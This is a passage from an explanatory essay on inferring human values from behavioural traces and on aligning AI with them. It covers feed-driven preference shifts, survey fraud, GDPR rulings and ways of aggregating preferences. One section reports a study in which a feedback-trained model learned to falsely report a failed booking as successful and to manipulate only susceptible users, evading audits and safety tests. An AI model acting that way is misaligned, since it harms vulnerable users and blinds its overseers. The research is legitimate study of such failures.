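A recommender that learns from clicks as they happen uses the middle row. If it plans far enough ahead, it will accept one bad reaction to get nine good ones. Afterwards, Bob's clicks and his survey answers will both show that he likes conspiracy theories, so a researcher who compared them would find perfect agreement.

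Developers could rely on Bob's original preferences instead, but then the system might keep acting on views he would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of its user, Charlie, while he still believes in some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging that thinking, which he might have come to question without it. The researchers compared eight goals for a system whose users' preferences can change. Each either rewarded some unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. Making a system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

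Sometimes we want people to be influenced. If the videos were piano lessons, and Bob were a boy who hated practising at first but grew to love it, most parents would be pleased. But the numbers recording his reactions could be identical in both cases, so we couldn't use them to tell the two apart.

Feeds change people's opinions. In Gauthier's experiment, switching to X's ranked feed made political views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. A shift of that size would raise the share of a group to the right of some dividing line from 50 to about 55 per cent. A survey taken afterwards would measure the new opinions accurately, but the feed would have helped to produce them. Broad values such as security or benevolence may change less than political attitudes, or more slowly.

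Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people to get a thumbs-up (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small model that already had safety training and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated users' ratings.

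Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a ticket booking failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to say it had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. When therapy patients wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, it learned to encourage them. When people were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the bad consequences, and far more of them went ahead. In this last case the model changed what people decided to do, while in the first two it mostly exploited how they gave ratings.

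The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy patients susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those patients and behave properly with the rest. A developer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of missing every susceptible patient. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect the problem either. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the manipulation but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

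Real users might not respond like the simulated ones. The experiment also made susceptible patients unusually easy to spot, because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But people who confide in a chatbot for months may make their weaknesses fairly obvious too, and today's best models are far more capable than the one in the experiment.

### Which defences work?

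*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared identity checks with two other ways of screening out fake participants, in an online survey of 11,114 Americans who had volunteered rather than being chosen at random. The identity check asked for people's names and addresses and kept only those who appeared in a national voter file. The other two methods were a commercial screening service and trap questions, such as whether people used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist.

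One sign of careless or dishonest respondents is that they say yes to almost everything:

| Screening method | Share of respondents removed | Share of the rest who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Commercial service | 48% | 2% |
| Identity check | 64% | 12% |

The identity check made the data worse because it mostly removed genuine respondents. About half the sample refused to give a name and address. Only 3 per cent of those who refused said yes to at least ten questions, compared with 12 per cent of those who gave their details. In a survey of values, this check would also remove many of the people who care most about privacy. Trap questions worked best in the 2024 survey, but Westwood's agent has since passed most checks of this type.

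Social media platforms could require stronger proof that each account belongs to a person. Schroeder and colleagues think this would make manipulation more expensive, but warn that millions of people have no identity documents, that criminals can take over verified accounts, and that dissidents and whistleblowers need to stay anonymous. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously. Even perfect proof of identity wouldn't stop a real person from joining a ratings campaign or copying an answer from a chatbot.

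Random samples give better protection because people can't volunteer for them. If a campaign has 10,000 supporters in a country of 50 million adults, a random sample of 1,000 adults will include 0.2 supporters on average. Mercer reports that polls recruiting people offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents. The people selected could still ask a chatbot for help. And a perfect random sample of people like Bob would show that they sincerely like conspiracy theories.

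Comparing sources can expose a fake if whoever made it would have to corrupt each source separately. A survey of randomly chosen people about vapes would have contradicted the consultation even if the bots had written long, thoughtful answers. Likes, posts and trending topics from one platform are much less useful, since the same fake accounts can produce all three.

To find out whether a system changes what people want, researchers need to measure preferences before people use it. They can then give the system to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and measure both groups again. News and other outside events should affect the two groups equally, so a difference between them is probably due to the system. The comparison can underestimate the effect if people who use the system influence friends who don't.

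Developers may be able to predict some of these changes before launch. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes software that learns how recommendations change people's preferences, then estimates how a new recommender would change them. In simulations, penalising the recommender for unwanted shifts kept preferences closer to what the researchers had defined as safe. With real people, developers would have to decide which shifts are safe and could check the predictions only against behaviour.

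A measurement from before exposure is also hard to get. Most people who use social media have already spent years with ranked feeds, and in Gauthier's experiment, moving people back to a chronological feed did not reverse the political effects. A baseline survey of those users today would therefore include any effects earlier systems had on their opinions.

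## If the measurements were accurate, should AI systems follow them?

Suppose a company could work out everyone's values perfectly from their behavioural traces. Its records cover the whole country, nobody has tampered with them, and no AI system has changed what people want. The company offers to adjust every chatbot, feed and automated service to match the results. People might still have good reasons to refuse, even though they could not object that the measurements were wrong.

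### The case for following traces

Most people never respond when a government or company asks for their views. The UK consultation on disposable vapes received fewer than 28,000 genuine responses, and MovieLens members ignored nearly 99 per cent of the prompts they saw. A woman with two jobs and a sick parent has less time for consultations than a lobbyist. But she still shops, searches and sends messages, so an AI system that learned from these traces would take some account of her without taking up her time.

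Traces can also show what people are willing to give up. In a survey, the same woman can say that privacy, low prices and convenience are all very important to her. If she pays an extra £3 a month for an app that doesn't track her, we learn that its privacy is worth at least £3 a month to her. We learn much less if she keeps the free app, because she may not have £3 to spare.

People who design consultations can only ask about subjects they have thought of. A developer might ask the public about swearing and politics but never think to ask whether the chatbot understands farmers. People decide for themselves what to search for and complain about, so traces can reveal subjects the developer overlooked. Using traces limits the designer's bias but doesn't remove it, since someone still has to choose which records to collect and what to count, as Facebook did with its list of interests.

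Another advantage is that traces arrive every day, so they keep up with people as they change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods fix people's preferences at the moment of data collection. A model trained on this year's ratings will still follow them in three years unless someone collects new ones.

### What people want and what should happen

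Suppose 80 per cent of people want chatbots to tell them whether their neighbours have criminal convictions. To conclude from this that chatbots should do so, we need a further premise, such as that AI systems should do whatever most people want, and measurement cannot establish such a premise.

Supporters of using behavioural traces can defend the premise that AI systems should follow accurate measurements of people's values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a tradition in economics that treats satisfying people's preferences as a proxy for their welfare, and welfare as good in itself. Supporters can also argue on democratic grounds that a company that ignores what the public wants has to follow somebody else's wishes, probably its own, and that it has no better claim to decide than the public does.

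Both defences give us a reason to take people's wants seriously, but neither makes those wants decisive. As Li notes, misinformed preferences are a poor guide to welfare. Carla, who wrongly believed that scrolling relaxed her, would be no better off with more videos. And democracies give people time to argue before acting on what most of them want at the moment, and their courts can strike down some popular laws.

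People also learn to want what they can get, as Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have argued. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise this as a problem for AI systems that aim to satisfy preferences. A girl who grows up where no secondary school admits girls may never look up courses, and may sincerely say that she doesn't want to study. An AI tutor that followed each child's preferences would offer physics to her brother and recipes to her, which would help to preserve the inequality between girls and boys.

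Overruling a girl's preference not to study physics would be risky too. Everyone's wants depend partly on what was available when they were growing up, so an official could dismiss anyone's preferences as "adapted". One compromise is to follow what people would want if they knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this helps when someone lacks information, but not when an oppressive or addictive environment has changed what they value. For example, the girl might learn all about physics and still not want to study it.

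A developer could avoid deciding which of the girl's wants are real by having the tutor offer both children the same subjects. If she takes up physics once it is offered, her earlier lack of interest was probably a result of her circumstances. If she still prefers cooking, the tutor can help her with that, and nobody has overruled her. But this only works for choices the developer can provide through the tutor, which include physics lessons but not a new school.

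Following traces could also undo one of the assumptions behind the perfect measurements, because AI systems that act on people's preferences can change those preferences, as the conspiracy videos did with Bob. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this objection to any system judged only by how well it satisfies expressed preferences. Daily updates would make the problem worse, because the system would keep learning from preferences it had helped to create.

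### One set of data, three policies

A majority may want something that harms a minority, and a more accurate measurement would only reproduce the majority's wishes more faithfully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who rate a model's answers for harmfulness. If most of them don't notice antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their pooled judgements will almost certainly cause harm.

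Someone might reply that perfect data would also show how badly the minority suffers, so a fair calculation would protect it. But that depends on the calculation. Suppose an AI system moderates a town's online forum and has to decide what to do with jokes that mock a religious minority. It can allow them, hide them behind a warning or block them. The perfect measurements include how satisfied each of the forum's 100 members would be with each policy, from 0 to 10:

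| Members | Posts and clicks per person | Allow | Warn | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 who love the jokes | 40 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 70 others | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 20 in the minority | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The best policy depends on how the developer combines these scores:

| What the developer looks at | Allow | Warn | Block | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, weighted by posts and clicks | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Allow |
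| Average satisfaction, with each person counted once | 4.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 | Warn |
| Satisfaction of the worst-off person | 0 | 3 | 5 | Block |

A well-known argument for adding up people's preferences comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose also that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The system's value for an option *x* must then be a weighted sum of each person's value for it:

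*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights (the *w*s). Counting acts gives a weight of 40 to each person who loves the jokes and 2 to each member of the minority, while counting people gives everyone a weight of 1. Harsanyi separately argued for equal weights because someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider each equally likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that real people satisfy the axioms, partly because people sometimes can't rank two options. They also think any comparison of one person's satisfaction with another's needs a moral justification.

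Protecting the worst-off person has a drawback too. If just one of the people who love the jokes rated blocking at 2 instead of 5, the warning would become the best option under this rule. The scale records both losing a joke and suffering mockery only as low scores. To treat them differently, the developer needs a principle from outside the data, such as a right to take part in the town's life without abuse.

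Developers already make this kind of choice, perhaps without noticing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual way of pooling many people's comparisons to train a chatbot is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each person gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to the last. In the forum, the warning wins with 170 points, against 110 for blocking and 20 for allowing the jokes. If the warning turned out to be worse for the minority and their score for it fell from 3 to 1, the average score would favour blocking by 6.1 to 5.8. The Borda count would stay the same, because it uses only the order of people's preferences.

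One way to protect minorities is to choose annotators from the people a harm would affect most, who often also understand it better. Another is to give those people a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted short stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders could have the right to refuse.

### A purchase isn't a vote

Someone who buys a cheap T-shirt hasn't agreed to have her purchase count as a vote for AI systems to give less weight to factory conditions.

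Shops respond to purchases without asking permission, and few people mind if a supermarket stocks more of the bread they buy. But that decision is about the same thing as the purchase. Voters also know what they are deciding, and can vote for better factory conditions without paying more for their clothes. If the company announced in advance what each purchase would count towards, some people would shop strategically, like the library members who borrowed books they never opened. So by asking for people's agreement, the company may lose the candid behaviour that made their traces useful.

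European law already restricts what companies can infer about people. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and certain other sensitive facts, unless an exception applies. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the exceptions, which include explicit consent, data that someone has clearly made public, and some research and statistical work.

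In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether this protection covers facts that someone would have to deduce. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's partner. Readers could often work out someone's sexual orientation from that name, though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The court ruled that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data. Its formal answer covers only sexual orientation, but its reasoning applies to personal data that could indirectly reveal other sensitive information.

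The court has since applied similar reasoning to ordinary online behaviour, in a 2023 ruling about Meta summarised in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Protection of personal data* (2024). Under the ruling, a social network is processing sensitive data if the data it collects about users' visits to other websites, or their orders there, reveal a sensitive fact. Clicking a "Like" button on such a site doesn't make the fact public unless the user has explicitly chosen to share it with an unlimited number of people.

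Orders for medicines that a pharmacist sold through Amazon were health data, even if the medicine was only probably for the buyer, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024). The court ruled this way even though its adviser, the Advocate General, had pointed out that people may buy non-prescription medicines to keep at home or to give to someone else (Haerting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*). A company that infers people's religion from their shopping therefore probably can't escape the rules by showing that its guesses are often wrong.

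None of these rulings concerned Schwartz values, so some cases remain unclear. A high hedonism score may not reveal a philosophical belief in the legal sense. But Kalimeri's team found that having a Bible app predicted tradition-minded values, and a tradition score based on such an app could easily reveal someone's religion.

The company could ask for explicit consent, but the court's standard for consent is demanding. In a 2019 case about an online lottery, it ruled that neither a box ticked by default nor pressing the button to enter the lottery counts as consent to tracking. In the Meta case, it held that users must be able to refuse unnecessary data processing without leaving the network, though the company may charge an appropriate fee for the alternative if necessary. If many people refused, the records would no longer cover the whole country, and the people missing from them would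 probably care more about privacy than the rest. Those who accepted would have agreed to the use of their data, which doesn't mean they agreed to live with whatever policy results.

These rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states oppose this definition but would allow sensitive data to be used to train AI models under new safeguards. They agreed on this position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and final negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own.

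### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are evidence of what matters to people but should not be the target of AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to act in line with human values. Their premise is that people form preferences from their values and reasons, which the preferences alone don't reveal.

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, a rational agent picks the action with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. The theory requires preferences to be consistent but gives no guidance about which ones are acceptable, so a bigot with consistent preferences can count as rational.

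Preferences also change over time and depend on the situation and on other people, so it is unclear which ones a system should follow. If the system combines a person's preferences at different ages, someone has to decide how much weight to give each age.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already train AI systems to meet standards rather than to match personal preferences, though they don't say so. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers is usually told to judge how helpful, truthful or harmless they are. She might personally enjoy an insulting answer and still mark it as harmful. She is judging how well the answer meets a standard, and training on many such judgements teaches the model an approximation of that standard. If so, developers should state the standards openly so that people can argue about them.

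The standards an AI system should follow depend on its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, whatever its passenger prefers. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking what a good human assistant would do. A good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, and doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. It gives weight to a person's values as well as their immediate requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. If Ben asked such an assistant for another video at midnight, it might remind him that he had planned to sleep, then leave the decision to him. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences.

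Many people have a stake in how AI systems behave, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate the standards the systems follow. They expect people to agree on general rules more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome. Negotiation would also avoid relying on one benevolent planner. Even a company that could measure everyone's preferences perfectly would still face pressure from investors and governments, and whoever controlled its system would have enormous power.

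If people fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no great loss in each person using an AI system that suits them, as long as it has little effect on anyone else. Where a system could harm others, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also suggest following rules that people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. But somebody has to predict those rules, so the outcome again depends on the developer's own judgement.

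*Position* (2026) raises the more serious objection that the procedure may endorse harmful values if the people negotiating hold them. It proposes a moral floor that no preference or agreement can lower, and accepts that this would rule out many of the preferences people actually have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer the objection, because they want the standards to be justifiable to every stakeholder on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The minority in the forum could reasonably reject a rule that exposed them to mockery. But people still have to decide what counts as reasonable and what the moral floor contains, and neither approach protects those whom everyone involved has overlooked.

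A system that followed negotiated norms would still have to learn them, and copying what people do is a poor way to do that. *Reading the Room* (2026) reports that language models tend to over-imitate, copying behaviour that isn't a norm, as young children often do. If everyone in an office eats lunch at their desk because the canteen is too small, a model might conclude that they are supposed to eat there. The paper proposes aligning AI with the norms a community shares and enforces. This would separate rules from habits, but a community can enforce a rule that most of its members privately dislike.

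### Asking the public about AI

The public can help set standards for AI only if someone asks for its views. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

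People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time, and especially often on honesty, humility and fairness. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some changes based on the rankings, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or as impractical.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. Participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer, but OpenAI didn't show these to anyone else, so others couldn't support a new concern.

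Participants also compared the answers to one prompt at a time, without weighing trade-offs between principles. They might have approved of a chatbot writing erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. OpenAI's staff considered some of these risks when they decided which changes to make. But they didn't show the participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether the participants would have thought the new rules reflected their views.

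Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, gave people more control over the agenda. About 1,000 Americans voted on possible rules for a chatbot and could add their own for others to vote on. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles, which overlapped by roughly half with those its staff had written. People could therefore raise subjects the company had missed, but they had little chance to discuss the short statements they voted on.

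A citizens' assembly gives a smaller group much more time. Organisers choose members at random, as for a jury, and the members hear evidence and debate it before they vote. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion and recommended that it become legal in many more circumstances. In a 2018 referendum, about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Organisers could use the same method for disputes about AI, such as what a chatbot should tell a teenager about drugs. But an assembly can't consider thousands of detailed cases, and people who can't spare five weekends are likely to turn down the invitation.

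Li warns that participation may deepen existing inequalities because it works best where people already have the time and institutions for it. But without participation, developers may miss important differences. Li cites a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, whose discussions produced rules for AI that differed from the developers' own.

### Using traces to ask better questions

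Traces can help with these efforts without setting the rules, for example by helping developers find faults. If people who write to a chatbot in Welsh rephrase their questions three times as often as people who write in English, the chatbot probably handles Welsh poorly, and the developer can investigate without knowing what Welsh speakers value.

Traces can also cast doubt on a survey. Suppose 90 per cent of respondents say it is easy to appeal against an automated decision about their benefits, but the website's records show that a third of people abandon the form halfway through. The survey may have reached only those who finished, or some people may have stopped because they realised the decision was correct. To find out, researchers would have to contact the people who abandoned the form.

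Behavioural traces can also show an assembly or a survey designer what to ask about. OpenAI chose its own prompts, but records of where users argue with a chatbot or give up on it could suggest others. An app could also ask individuals about their habits. If Ben has watched videos past midnight on nine of the last ten nights, it could ask whether he wants a reminder to stop. If he says no, he has lost a few seconds. If the app assumed the answer instead, it might block videos he wants or keep supplying ones he doesn't.

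However, asking a question can itself cause harm. A chatbot might infer from a teenager's searches that he is losing his faith and ask whether he wants to talk about it. If he shares the computer with his family, his parents may see the question before he does.
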